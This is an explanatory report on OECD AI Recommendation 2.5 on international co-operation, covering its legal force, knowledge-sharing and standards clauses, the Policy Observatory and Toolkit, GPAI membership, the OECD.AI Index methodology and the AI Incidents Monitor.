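# OECD AI Principle 2.5: International Co-operation for Trustworthy AI

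## What Recommendation 2.5 says and what it commits governments to

Recommendation 2.5 covers co-operation between governments in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its four clauses cover joint work on trustworthy AI, the sharing of knowledge, global technical standards, and statistics that allow comparison between countries. The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, most of them rich, that governments use to compare policies, collect statistics and agree on common approaches.

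An expert group of more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities worked on the principles between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of government delegates, now called the Digital Policy Committee, turned the group's work into a draft, and the OECD's Council adopted it at a meeting of ministers on 22 May 2019. The Council has since revised the text twice, replacing the definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023 and making broader changes on 3 May 2024.

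The first half of the Recommendation sets out five principles for everyone with an active role in building or running AI systems: inclusive growth and sustainable development; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The second half makes five recommendations to governments, covering research investment, the wider digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation (Recommendation 2.5). The OECD often calls all ten items "principles", so Recommendation 2.5 is also called Principle 2.5.

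Governments that formally accept the Recommendation are called Adherents, whether or not they belong to the OECD. The first 42 were the 36 countries then in the OECD plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). By December 2023 there were 46, made up of 38 OECD Members and eight others, including Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine, according to the OECD's report to the Council on implementation (2024). The European Union had joined by May 2024, bringing the total to 47. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten Adherents from outside the OECD, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). That makes 48, although the OECD still gives 47 on its overview page.

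China, India and Russia are not on the list, but all three belong to the G20, a group of large economies. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted the Recommendation, G20 leaders at the Osaka summit welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from it. Welcoming a text at a summit commits a government to less than adhering to one, and it doesn't include the government in the OECD's follow-up.

### Legal force

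OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, unlike Decisions, which bind every Member that did not abstain when the Council adopted them. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a "political commitment", with an expectation that Adherents "will do their best" to carry it out. The text contains no penalties, complaints procedure or review of individual countries, so an Adherent that ignored Recommendation 2.5 altogether would risk little more than embarrassment.

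Countries that want to join the OECD cannot treat adherence to the Recommendation as optional. The conditions in an OECD accession document from 2024 include accepting all the organisation's substantive legal instruments in force at the time of the invitation, and the Recommendation is one of them. Acceptance still does not turn the text into law.

In *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the 2024 revision, the OECD argued that each government can adapt non-binding principles to its own circumstances at a manageable pace. That is plausible for a group that includes countries as different as Iceland and Saudi Arabia. Adherents' answers to an OECD questionnaire in December 2023 show the drawbacks. Some reported that the principles were so general that they struggled to turn them into practical measures, and several thought that dealing with AI's risks would also require regulation.

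### Co-operation and the sharing of AI knowledge

Every sentence of Recommendation 2.5 uses the verb "should". Its instruction that governments should co-operate is a little firmer than the wording elsewhere in the same half of the text, such as Recommendation 2.1, under which they "should consider" public investment in research. But the four clauses contain no sums of money, deadlines or minimum level of activity, so it is hard to say when a government has fallen short.

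Under clause (a), the most general, governments should "actively co-operate", together with stakeholders (the organisations and individuals involved in or affected by AI), to advance the principles and the responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI. The clause includes developing countries among these governments, as partners and not merely recipients of aid. Most developing countries are not Adherents, however, and in Part VII of the Recommendation the Council only invites non-Adherents to take account of the text and adhere to it.

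A government might act on clause (a) by funding AI training abroad, opening its research programmes to partners in poorer countries, or helping a ministry elsewhere to write a strategy. The OECD's 2024 report lists four examples under capacity building in developing countries. One is Germany's "FAIR Forward" programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023 and promoted open and sustainable AI development. The other three are the work of international organisations: a training centre for Asia and the Pacific, a fact-checking tool that the United Nations Development Programme has used in Zambia, Kenya and Honduras, and a World Bank initiative. Adherents help to pay for such organisations, but the examples are weak evidence that any particular government changed its behaviour because of clause (a).

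Clause (b) asks governments to share AI knowledge with one another, "as appropriate", through the OECD and other global and regional bodies. The Recommendation defines AI knowledge broadly as what people need to understand an AI system and take part in its lifecycle, including data, code, algorithms, models, research, know-how, training programmes and best practices. The words "as appropriate", which appear nowhere else in Recommendation 2.5, let each government decide what to withhold on grounds of security, privacy or commercial secrecy. Without them, the clause would have governments foster the exchange of source code and trained models.

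In practice, a government can satisfy clause (b) with little effort by sending officials to meetings and reporting its policies to a shared database such as the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the OECD's public website on AI policy. Other forms of co-operation are more demanding. Canada and France founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020 to run joint research and pilot projects, and the British government used its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 to commission an international report on the state of the science. The OECD's 2024 report cites both as co-operation under Recommendation 2.5, along with trade agreements that mention AI, such as the one Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020.

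Under the second sentence of clause (b), governments should "encourage" international initiatives that cross sectors and are open to many kinds of participant, to build long-term expertise. The word fits because companies own most of the advanced models and much of the know-how behind them. Governments can share what they hold themselves, but they have to persuade companies to share the rest, as the G7 governments did with the voluntary Reporting Framework, in which AI developers publish accounts of how they manage risk.

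### Technical standards and the definition of an AI system

Clause (c) asks governments to promote global technical standards for "interoperable and trustworthy AI", which a wide range of stakeholders should draw up by consensus. A technical standard sets out agreed terms, requirements or test methods, so that an engineer in one country and an auditor in another can work to the same specification. The OECD does not write technical standards for AI. When it calls the Recommendation an intergovernmental "standard", it means a policy standard, not a specification that a product can pass or fail.

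The clause names no standards body. The main global forum for AI standards is SC 42, a subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. It produced ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also write AI standards. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, many of which, including Germany's DIN and the American ANSI, are private associations. Governments therefore act indirectly. They can pay for experts to attend, send their own, refer to the finished standards in procurement rules, or build them into law.

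The word "global" in clause (c) might constrain governments. The European Union, an Adherent, has asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for its AI Act, and a company that follows the resulting standards for high-risk systems is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Clause (c) does not forbid regional standards like these, and the European bodies can adopt ISO and IEC texts where they fit. A government that put most of its effort into regional standards would not be doing what the clause describes, but the word "promote" is too loose for anyone to call this a breach.

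There is little evidence that the OECD has promoted the clause on technical standards. Its 2024 report lists four types of co-operation under Recommendation 2.5 (research, multi-stakeholder initiatives, trade agreements and capacity building), and technical standards are not among them. The report's list of selected projects that help governments carry out the five recommendations includes only one for 2.5, globalpolicy.ai, an online platform that the OECD shares with other intergovernmental organisations. Several Adherents told the OECD that it was important to translate the principles into technical standards and certification. At least one government sees the OECD as a partner in this work. *Kazakhstan has approved national standards for artificial intelligence* names the OECD, along with ISO and the ITU, as an organisation with which the Kazakh government's planned AI standards hub would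 collaborate, but does not specify what the OECD would contribute.

The OECD's definition of an AI system, which is in Part I of the Recommendation rather than in 2.5, has been used much more widely. The November 2023 version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. Systems vary in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The revision added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI.

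The timing helped the new wording spread, because the OECD Council adopted it about a month before the EU's negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act. The Act's definition follows it closely, and this has legal consequences because the definition helps determine which products and companies the law covers. Negotiators at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also used the wording in their Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. Two years later, a draft resolution in the report by Karamanli (2026), *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, was still urging states to ratify it so that it could enter into force.

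The OECD also counts the United States and the United Nations among the users of its definition. Use in guidance is weaker than use in a statute. Two jurisdictions that share a definition can still have different rules, but they avoid an argument about what the rules apply to. On the evidence so far, the OECD has done more to create common ground between legal systems by supplying a one-paragraph definition that legislators could copy than through anything traceable to clause (c).

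### Indicators and the 2024 revision

Under clause (d), governments should encourage the development of internationally comparable indicators of AI research, development and deployment, use these indicators themselves, and gather evidence on how far they have put the Recommendation's principles into practice. A government that took this seriously would have its statistical office add questions about AI to business surveys, using definitions that match those of other countries, and would rely on the results when making policy. The requirement of "their own use" is probably the easiest part of Recommendation 2.5 to check, because anyone reading a government's strategy can see whether it cites comparable figures.

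In May 2024 the OECD replaced "metrics" with "indicators" in this clause, the only change to the wording of Recommendation 2.5 itself. The OECD's 2024 report proposed this as a minor revision on the grounds that "indicators" was clearer. The new word is clearer because people who work on AI generally use "metric" for a measure of how a system performs, such as the share of X-ray images that a diagnostic system classifies correctly. The share of a country's firms that use AI is an indicator. An engineer can improve the X-ray metric by retraining the model, but the indicator changes only when many firms change what they do. The metric misleads if the test images do not resemble those in real hospitals, while the indicator misleads if one country's survey counts spam filters as AI and another's does not.

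The OECD has not been consistent about whether the indicators in clause (d) should describe AI systems or countries. Its web page on the recommendation, *International co-operation for trustworthy AI (Principle 2.5)*, gives the new wording of the clause, but the explanation below it still refers to metrics for the performance of AI systems, such as accuracy, fairness and robustness. The OECD has also published "AI Capability Indicators", which compare what AI can do with human abilities and so describe the technology rather than any country. However, clause (d) refers to research, development and deployment and calls for international comparability, which suggests that it means statistics about countries.

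A second change altered the meaning of clause (b) but not its wording. In 2024 the Council added managing risks to the definition of AI knowledge, so governments should now help to share knowledge of how to handle the dangers of AI systems as well as how to build and use them.

The most substantial new commitment to co-operate is in a different recommendation, 2.3(a). Governments should now work with one another, as well as within their own borders, towards "interoperable governance and policy environments", but only "as appropriate", which again leaves each government to judge how far to go. The Council was responding to the growing number of AI policies around the world. The OECD uses "interoperable governance" to mean frameworks that are compatible and able to address common problems. It distinguishes this from interoperability between technologies, which is the more natural reading of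 "interoperable" in clause 2.5(c). Two countries could keep different AI laws and still have interoperable governance if, for example, each accepted the risk assessment that a company had prepared for the other.

### What the Council asks of the OECD itself

Recommendation 2.5 applies to governments. Part VIII, at the end of the text, applies to the OECD's own bodies and uses the verb "instructs" instead of "recommends". The Council instructs the Digital Policy Committee, acting through its Working Party on AI Governance, to continue its work on AI, develop a measurement framework, write practical guidance, provide a forum for exchanging information on AI policy, and report back to the Council.

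Part VIII's instructions to the OECD overlap with 2.5. Clause (b) and the instruction on a forum both concern shared knowledge, and clause (d) and the instruction on measurement both concern statistics. But Adherents are responsible for the clauses and the OECD for the instructions, so the OECD can meet its instructions in full while Adherents do very little, or the reverse. When the OECD (2026) published its OECD.AI Index, a composite measure of how far countries carry out the Recommendation, it was doing the kind of work that Part VIII requires. The index's existence doesn't show whether a given government has encouraged comparable indicators or uses them. The same is true of the Observatory, which the OECD opened in February 2020 to provide the forum: its existence doesn't show what a given government has done to share knowledge.

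Unlike Recommendation 2.5, the instruction to report sets deadlines. In 2019 the Council gave the committee five years to report, and the committee did so in April 2024, finding progress on 2.5. The current text requires another report within five years of the revision (by May 2029) and at least one every ten years after that.

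## The OECD.AI Policy Observatory and the sharing of knowledge

Governments share AI knowledge through the OECD mainly by describing their policies on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, whose core is a database of national AI initiatives. A ministry can learn from these descriptions that another country has set up an AI regulator or a scholarship scheme, and which office runs it. They don't include code, data or models, which clause (b) also covers because the Recommendation counts them as AI knowledge.

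### How a policy enters the database

Each government can appoint one or more national contact points. Twice a year the OECD invites them to report new policies and correct old entries through a structured survey. In its guidance for contact points, last updated in February 2023, the OECD asks which bodies co-ordinate a country's AI policy, what the country is doing to carry out the five recommendations to governments, and how it is responding to ethical problems such as unfairness or a lack of transparency. For every initiative, the contact point picks at least one of 25 policy instruments, such as "National strategies, agendas and plans", and answers further questions about budget, private funding and evaluation. Users can then search by country, type of instrument or target group. An entry without an instrument is less likely to appear in searches.

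In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the Adherents and the EU. In 2025 the OECD replaced it with the Policy Navigator, which started with more than 1,300 initiatives, better filters and a visible date for the latest change to each entry. By June 2026 the Navigator had 2,297 initiatives and 1,091 documents from more than 80 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. OECD analysts add entries alongside the contact points, and shortly before June 2026 they searched for missing policies and uploaded them, so the increase since January 2024 does not mean that AI policy doubled.

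Costa Rica's national AI strategy is a typical example of a policy entry supplied by a contact point. The entry, the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2025), is dated 9 July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it the next day. (The Navigator's entry about itself has the same date, so this may be when the OECD moved older records to the new platform.) The contact point named the science ministry as responsible for writing and carrying out the strategy, described public consultations and workshops, and reported that participating institutions sign commitment agreements so that the government can monitor them. The entry lists the budget as "not available" and the action plan as "under construction". The contact point also reported that the strategy had been evaluated but that the results were not public.

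A user could compare this strategy with South Korea's AI Basic Act, a law that took effect in January 2026. An OECD analyst, not the Korean contact point, added the act's entry, the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), almost six months later. The analyst filed it under "AI policy initiatives, programmes and projects", so a user looking for laws could easily miss it. Costa Rica's entry covers budget, monitoring and evaluation, while Korea's mostly describes how the law passed and what it requires. A user can learn from the two entries that both policies exist and whom to ask about them, but not which approach is working better.

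### An outside check of the entries

Costa Rica's unpublished evaluation is part of an older pattern. In *Building Trust in AI*, Aaronson (2023) compared all 814 entries that the database held in August 2022, from 62 governments, with national sources. Removing duplicates and about 30 blank entries left 780. Governments reported that they had evaluated 48 of these, but Aaronson could find only four evaluations. Of the others, 27 had no link to an evaluation and eight linked to reports that did not test whether the programme had met its aims. Elsewhere in the database, some links were dead, some entries were out of date, and there was no sign that some reported activities, such as public consultations, had taken place. Aaronson also found relatively few efforts to build international co-operation or to help other countries develop their AI capacity, the activities covered by Recommendation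 2.5.

OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them, and that contact points often lack complete information from other parts of their governments. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes were decades old. The OECD's point about timing is reasonable for new programmes, but it doesn't explain why governments reported evaluations that nobody could find. Aaronson still considered the Observatory the best source in the world on public policy for AI, and no rival collected as much.

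The OECD has since made entries quicker to update. It describes the Navigator's contents as "vetted", meaning that someone has reviewed each entry, but the Secretariat still does not check whether the policies are effective.

### Experts, tools and the AI Policy Toolkit

The OECD launched a network of outside experts, ONE AI, together with the Observatory. By early 2024 the network had more than 400 members from government, business, universities and civil society. They worked in six groups, which met every month or two to discuss subjects such as AI incidents, computing capacity and privacy. They also advised the government delegates on the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance.

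The Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI is more useful to people who build or run AI systems than to ministries. Organisations around the world submit software, procedures and training materials, and the OECD classifies them by the principle they serve, such as transparency or safety. In early 2024 the Catalogue had over 700 tools, but only 34 dealt specifically with generative AI, more than a year after the release of ChatGPT. At a meeting in February 2026, ministers from GPAI countries backed a call for more open-source tools (GPAI, 2026).

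The AI Policy Toolkit, which the OECD released in June 2026, addresses the Adherents' complaint that the principles are hard to turn into practical measures. An official answers questions on one or more of six subjects, which are governance, research and investment, energy and computing, data, adoption, and skills. The official marks each possible policy as "no/don't know", "planned", "in progress" or "implemented", and each subject takes about 15 to 30 minutes. The Toolkit then lists what the country lacks and gives examples from elsewhere, up to three from the same UN region and up to ten worldwide. A Central American government with no way of monitoring its AI strategy might see how Costa Rica monitors its own.

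To find the examples, software compares passages from OECD and Navigator documents with a written description of the policy. Three language models then separately classify each document by whether it deals with that policy. The Toolkit shows a document if at least two models classify it as relevant with enough confidence and discards it if none does. An OECD analyst decides the remaining cases. Users can also ask questions about one document at a time and see each answer next to the pages it came from, which makes an invented answer easier to catch.

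The Toolkit gives no scores or rankings, partly because officials at the OECD's workshops wanted guidance and not an audit. The OECD acknowledges in the *AI Policy Toolkit*'s list of frequently asked questions that the Toolkit works only in English and has too few examples from lower-income countries for some policies. The questionnaire also leaves out any policy for which the OECD found no example, so a government can learn that it lacks something other countries have, but not that every country has the same gap. The OECD released the first version without formal end-to-end testing by users, and it had not yet checked the models' judgements against a fixed set of human ones.

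In a post that the OECD (2026) published when the Toolkit was released, a Costa Rican minister set a fair test for it. The minister expected that within a year, by June 2027, there would be concrete cases where the Toolkit "moved a country from principle to practice".

### The 2024 finding of "progress"

In its 2024 report, the OECD concluded that the evidence showed "progress by Adherents" on Recommendation 2.5, and that the recommendation was growing in importance. It based the second conclusion on the spread of national AI policies, the many international initiatives of 2023 and the increasing role of geopolitics. These are good reasons to think governments need to co-operate, but they don't show that co-operation is working.

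The finding of progress rests on a list of initiatives, with no baseline or measure of effect. Some of these initiatives did not result from the Recommendation. The Partnership on AI, a group of technology companies and non-profit organisations, dates from 2016, three years before the Council adopted the text. Another, South Korea's AI Ethics Policy Forum, appears to be a domestic body. The closest the report comes to a before-and-after comparison is its count of national AI strategies. Only a few countries had one in 2017, and 41 of the 46 Adherents had one by January 2024. The increase is large, but it measures domestic policy and began before 2019. The report also puts the Observatory's audience at more than 50,000 monthly users by mid-2023, but this figure does not show how they use the material.

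The committee behind the report consists of government delegates, so the Adherents were in effect assessing their own work. They reached the same conclusion, in almost the same words, about the recommendations on the policy environment and on skills. The December 2023 questionnaire could have provided a check on this assessment, but the OECD summarises most of the answers with "some" or "several", and its two charts draw on only 17 and 7 respondents.

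Adherents said their main difficulty was turning principles into practical measures. This concerned the five values-based principles more than Recommendation 2.5, but it still bears on the verdict of "progress", because sharing knowledge is meant to help countries learn how others solved the same problem. Several governments used the same questionnaire to ask the OECD for case studies, practical guidance and training. Fewer should have been asking if the Observatory had been sharing knowledge well for four years. "Progress" fairly describes the amount of activity, but the report contains almost no evidence about its results.

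### Who takes part

In July 2024 the OECD and GPAI combined their work on AI in a single partnership under the GPAI name. GPAI had approved the plan at its Executive Council on 26 June (GPAI, 2024). The new partnership began with 44 countries (the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) and the European Union. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the number of countries to 46. All members take part on an equal footing, so India and Senegal have a standing in GPAI that they lack on the OECD Council.

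The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists the conditions for new members. A country must adhere to the Recommendation, show that it plays an active part in responsible AI, be able to nominate experts and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an application. This is probably a bigger obstacle than the fee, which is small for most governments.

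GPAI's membership does not match the list of Adherents. India, Senegal and Serbia joined GPAI before these conditions applied and are not Adherents, while Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine are Adherents but not members of GPAI. Senegal is the only African country in GPAI and Egypt is the only African Adherent, which is a poor result for a recommendation that names developing countries as partners in co-operation.

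The OECD has done more to consult developing countries than to admit them. It held four workshops on the Toolkit, two in Thailand and one each in Costa Rica and Kenya, and African participants asked for practical guidance that took account of their limited resources. Niger and India joined Costa Rica, Norway and South Korea at a public session that covered the Toolkit, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*. The OECD also worked with Saudi Arabia on an Arabic-language observatory for the Middle East and North Africa, as Alriyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* notes. This work may produce better tools, but Thailand and Kenya are not in GPAI and have no vote on its future work.

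### China and the case for a wider forum

China has not joined GPAI either, so its main formal tie to the OECD's principles is still the G20 version.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the forum small. Governments that have already agreed on a text about human rights and democratic values can work on details instead of debating those principles, and they may be more willing to share information about failures and security problems. Each new member would also make consensus harder to reach. GPAI's ministers took this position in February 2026, when they called for expansion "on the basis of shared values". But at the same meeting they welcomed Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. Whether a government counts as like-minded now seems to depend more on its willingness to sign the Recommendation than on its political system, which weakens the argument for limiting the forum to democracies.

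The case against the forum is that it leaves out China, one of the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, and that countries outside it can organise elsewhere. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed and will host. The signatories included Russia, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brazil and Serbia also signed, although both belong to GPAI. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China says the organisation will concentrate on building capacity in poorer countries, where the OECD's reach is weakest. The organisation is not yet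 fully operational, so it is too early to say whether it will deliver more than the OECD has.

A smaller forum is defensible for collecting policy records and comparable statistics, because the information from other countries is still useful without China's. It is much harder to defend as the main place where governments deal with risks from advanced AI, since any understanding reached there would not cover Chinese developers.

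The OECD's links with organisations that have a wider membership only partly make up for this. The OECD set up the globalpolicy.ai coalition with seven other intergovernmental organisations, including UNESCO, to which China belongs. Their staff keep one another informed and try to make their work on AI compatible, but the coalition does not bring governments together.

The United Nations has drawn on the OECD's work on AI. The OECD advised the UN's AI advisory body in 2024. In April 2026 it submitted input for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for July, in which it supported compatibility between different countries' approaches. On 1 July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report that cited the Observatory, GPAI and two of the OECD's measurement projects. These citations show that the OECD's material reaches experts who advise a much larger group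 of countries, but not that governments outside the OECD's circle use it.

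## Measuring AI in ways that countries can compare

Clause (d) asks governments for comparable statistics, but for years the OECD had no overall measure of how far countries were carrying out the Recommendation. In its 2024 report, the OECD described the twice-yearly survey of national contact points as its main tool for tracking implementation. Such a survey can count policies, but it can't show how much AI research a country produces or how many of its firms use AI. On 19 February 2026, the OECD published the OECD.AI Index to provide a broader measure. This composite index combines many statistics into one score for each country.

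The OECD's *AI Index*, a web page from the planning stage, describes an index that would draw on all ten principles, include as many countries as possible and inform the 2024 review of the Recommendation. The finished Index came out almost two years after that review. It covers only the five recommendations to governments and includes only the OECD's 38 members, so Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and the other Adherents from outside the OECD have no score.

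Leaving out the five values-based principles is the bigger loss, because the OECD had wanted to assess whether countries' AI policies and practices were trustworthy as well as innovative. Transparency, safety and accountability no longer have their own components, so a high score is not evidence that the AI systems used in a country are safe or fair.

### How the Index turns statistics into a score

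The Index has five components, one for each recommendation to governments. Each component has several sub-components, each with at least one indicator, for a total of 28 indicators. According to the OECD, some indicators already existed on the Observatory and others are new, and users can explore most of the underlying data in the Observatory's "Live data" section.

Much of that live data comes from outside suppliers. The OECD lists OpenAlex and Scopus for research papers, LinkedIn for jobs and skills, Preqin for investment and GitHub for software development. These databases are large and up to date, but nobody designed them as balanced samples of a country's population. LinkedIn, for example, covers a much larger share of workers in the Netherlands than in Japan, so counting AI skills on its profiles will miss more people in Japan.

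The OECD first has to harmonise the data so that a figure means the same thing in every country. Investment figures, for example, depend heavily on definitions. Using a method developed with the European Commission, the OECD estimated that the EU invested about €257 billion in AI in 2023, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion depending on the assumptions. Skills made up 41% of the total, and research and development made up 13%, or roughly €33 billion. Two countries could therefore report very different amounts for the same activity if one counted training and the other did not.

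The next step is imputation, which means estimating missing figures. Even rich countries have gaps in their data. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* draws on a separate index of digital government, whose 2025 edition has no data for Germany or the United States because neither took part in the survey. A statistician can fill such a gap with an older figure or the average for similar countries. This keeps the country in the index, but its score then mixes measurements with estimates, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which is which.

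Indicators also come in different units, such as papers per person or dollars, and the OECD has to put them on one scale before combining them. The usual method, known as min-max scaling, gives the lowest country 0, the highest country 1 and everyone else a value in between:

scaled value = (country's figure − lowest figure) ÷ (highest figure − lowest figure)

The OECD scores each sub-component of the OECD.AI Index from 0 to 1 and then takes an average, as Russo, Mollins and Rispal explain in a chapter on AI in Estonia. Their one-line explanation is consistent with two ways of weighting that average. International co-operation makes up a fifth of the score if the five components count equally. If every sub-component counts equally instead, a recommendation with four sub-components has twice the weight of a recommendation with two.

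An invented example shows why the choice matters. Country A is strong in research and Country B is strong in co-operation.

| | Research | Co-operation | Score with equal weights | Score with 30% research, 70% co-operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Country B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Country A leads when the weights are equal, but Country B overtakes it when enough weight shifts to co-operation that research falls below about 43%, even though neither country has changed. No statistical test can establish that one set of weights is correct, because choosing them is a judgement about what matters.

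A new country can have the same effect. Suppose the research scores came from min-max scaling of papers per million people, where the lowest figure was 10 and the highest was 100. Country A had 91 and Country B had 55. If a country with 190 papers per million then joins the index, A's research score drops from 0.9 to 0.45 and B's from 0.5 to 0.25. With equal weights and the same co-operation scores as before, B now leads by 0.475 to 0.425. The OECD plans to extend its Index to other Adherents and to members of GPAI. If it scales the data this way, countries already in the Index could move up or down simply because Singapore or India has joined.

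### Co-operation is hard to count

Recommendation 2.5 has its own component, but the actions it covers are harder to measure than research or investment. Membership of international bodies is easy to count but would be almost useless here. All 38 countries in the Index adhere to the Recommendation and belong to GPAI, so an indicator based on either would give them all the same score. Counting treaty signatures would distinguish between countries a little better, but it wouldn't measure whether governments have acted on their commitments.

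Joint research is closer to real co-operation. The Observatory already uses the institutions listed on AI papers to count those with authors in different countries. The OECD warns that this information is available for only about 51% of AI publications in OpenAlex, so the figures may be too low. The harder problem is that researchers choose their own co-authors. A scientist in Luxembourg has few colleagues at home and will often write with foreigners whatever the government does, while one in the United States can find most specialists at home. A ranking by share of international papers would therefore probably favour small countries.

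Joint papers also have little to do with most of 2.5. A government could act on clause (a) by paying for training in Kenya, or on clause (c) by sending engineers to technical standards meetings, and neither would necessarily produce a paper. Better indicators would be the money a government spends on AI projects with poorer countries, the number of experts it supports in global standards bodies, and the share of its official AI statistics that follow international definitions. These would still measure effort rather than results, but effort is at least something a government controls.

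### Results and criticism

The OECD calculated the Index for 2023 and 2024 and found large differences between countries and between components, according to the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. It also tested the results for robustness and sensitivity. In a sensitivity test, statisticians change a choice, such as the weights or the method of filling gaps, then recalculate the scores to see how much they change. This can show that a country's position depends on one arbitrary decision, but not that an indicator measures the wrong thing.

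Estonia is known as a pioneer of online government, but Russo and colleagues report that it scored roughly the same as the OECD average in the 2024 OECD.AI Index. It scored higher than Latvia and Poland, and its main strengths were in the public policy environment. In the OECD's separate work on AI in government, Estonia is consistently among the strongest countries, along with France, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The two results are compatible because the Index also covers research, investment and skills, but a minister could cite only the more favourable one.

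The Estonian case also shows how quickly the data go out of date. The share of Estonian firms using AI rose from around 14% in 2024 to 23.4% in 2025. When the OECD published the 2024 scores in February 2026, the 2024 data on business use were already badly out of date.

Many organisations publish AI indexes, and they disagree about what to include. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares the methods of the main ones, including those of Oxford Insights, the International Monetary Fund and Tortoise Media. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which describes Stanford University's index, criticises the use of general statistics such as internet access or the number of science and engineering graduates, because they may not measure progress in AI. A country with good broadband but little AI could score well on such an index. Stanford's tool lets users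 set their own weights. The weights are still subjective, but users can see how much the ranking depends on them.

An index built around values produces a different set of leaders. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, ranks 80 countries by their AI policies and practices, with Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at the top. The United States is not in that group, although its companies attract 75% of the value of the world's venture capital deals in AI. A government that asks which countries lead in AI therefore has to specify whether it means policy, investment or something else.

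Governments may also focus on raising their scores. Publishing a strategy is easier than carrying it out, so an index that counts strategies rewards the easier step. The Observatory's database already has this weakness, since governments reported evaluations there that an outside researcher could not find.

The OECD has answers to several of these objections. It uses AI-specific data where available and does not claim to measure general digital maturity, which largely deals with the complaint about broadband and graduates. It consulted an expert group that included people from Stanford, Oxford and the European Commission and met eight times over two years. It also states that the Index is "not intended as a country ranking", nor as an absolute measure of implementation or a list of policies that countries should adopt.

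The answer on ranking is only partly convincing. Anyone can rank countries by their scores, which run from 0 to 1, and the OECD's own economists compared Estonia with its neighbours within months of publication. A government that wants to learn from the results would do better to ignore the total and look at the component scores, because a low one at least suggests which part of its policy to examine.

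The warning about change over time is more damaging. The OECD presents the Index as a way to monitor progress, but it also tells users to treat year-to-year changes with care because the indicators and data may change. A higher score next year will therefore not be enough to show that a country has done more to carry out the Recommendation. The OECD could reduce the problem by recalculating earlier years' scores whenever it changes the method.

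### The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor

The OECD also uses its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to count the harm that AI causes. An incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of someone's rights or damage to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a driverless car hitting a cyclist is an incident, while one running a red light on an empty street is a hazard.

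The Monitor relies on press reports. Event Registry, a commercial service, collects news articles from around the world and groups those about the same event. Software then picks out the events that appear to involve harm or danger from AI. Using press reports is much cheaper than asking every government to investigate and report, and it works in countries that have no reporting system.

The media reported an average of 324 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2025, about three and a half times as many as the 92 a month in 2022. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann gave the monthly figures in a speech in India in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026).

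The Monitor's count depends on how many events happen, what share of them journalists write about and what share of those the software recognises, so a count three and a half times as high does not mean that AI did three and a half times as much harm. The count would rise by the same amount if the true number of events doubled and the share reaching the press rose by three-quarters. Something like this is quite likely, because newspapers began to give AI far more attention after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. For example, they began to report an error by an insurer's software as a story about AI rather than about insurance.

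The count also includes hazards, so part of the increase may be events in which nobody was hurt. Many more people also used AI in 2025 than in 2022, so harm per user could have fallen while the total rose. Press coverage is unlikely to explain the whole increase, however, because wider use creates more opportunities for things to go wrong. The figures support only the conclusion that reported problems have become much more common.

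Comparisons between countries are weaker still. A country with a free press and many technology reporters will appear to have more incidents than one where journalists cannot criticise the police's use of facial recognition. News coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events. If an algorithm wrongly rejects benefit claims for years, the people affected may not know that an algorithm was involved, and the press may not report it.

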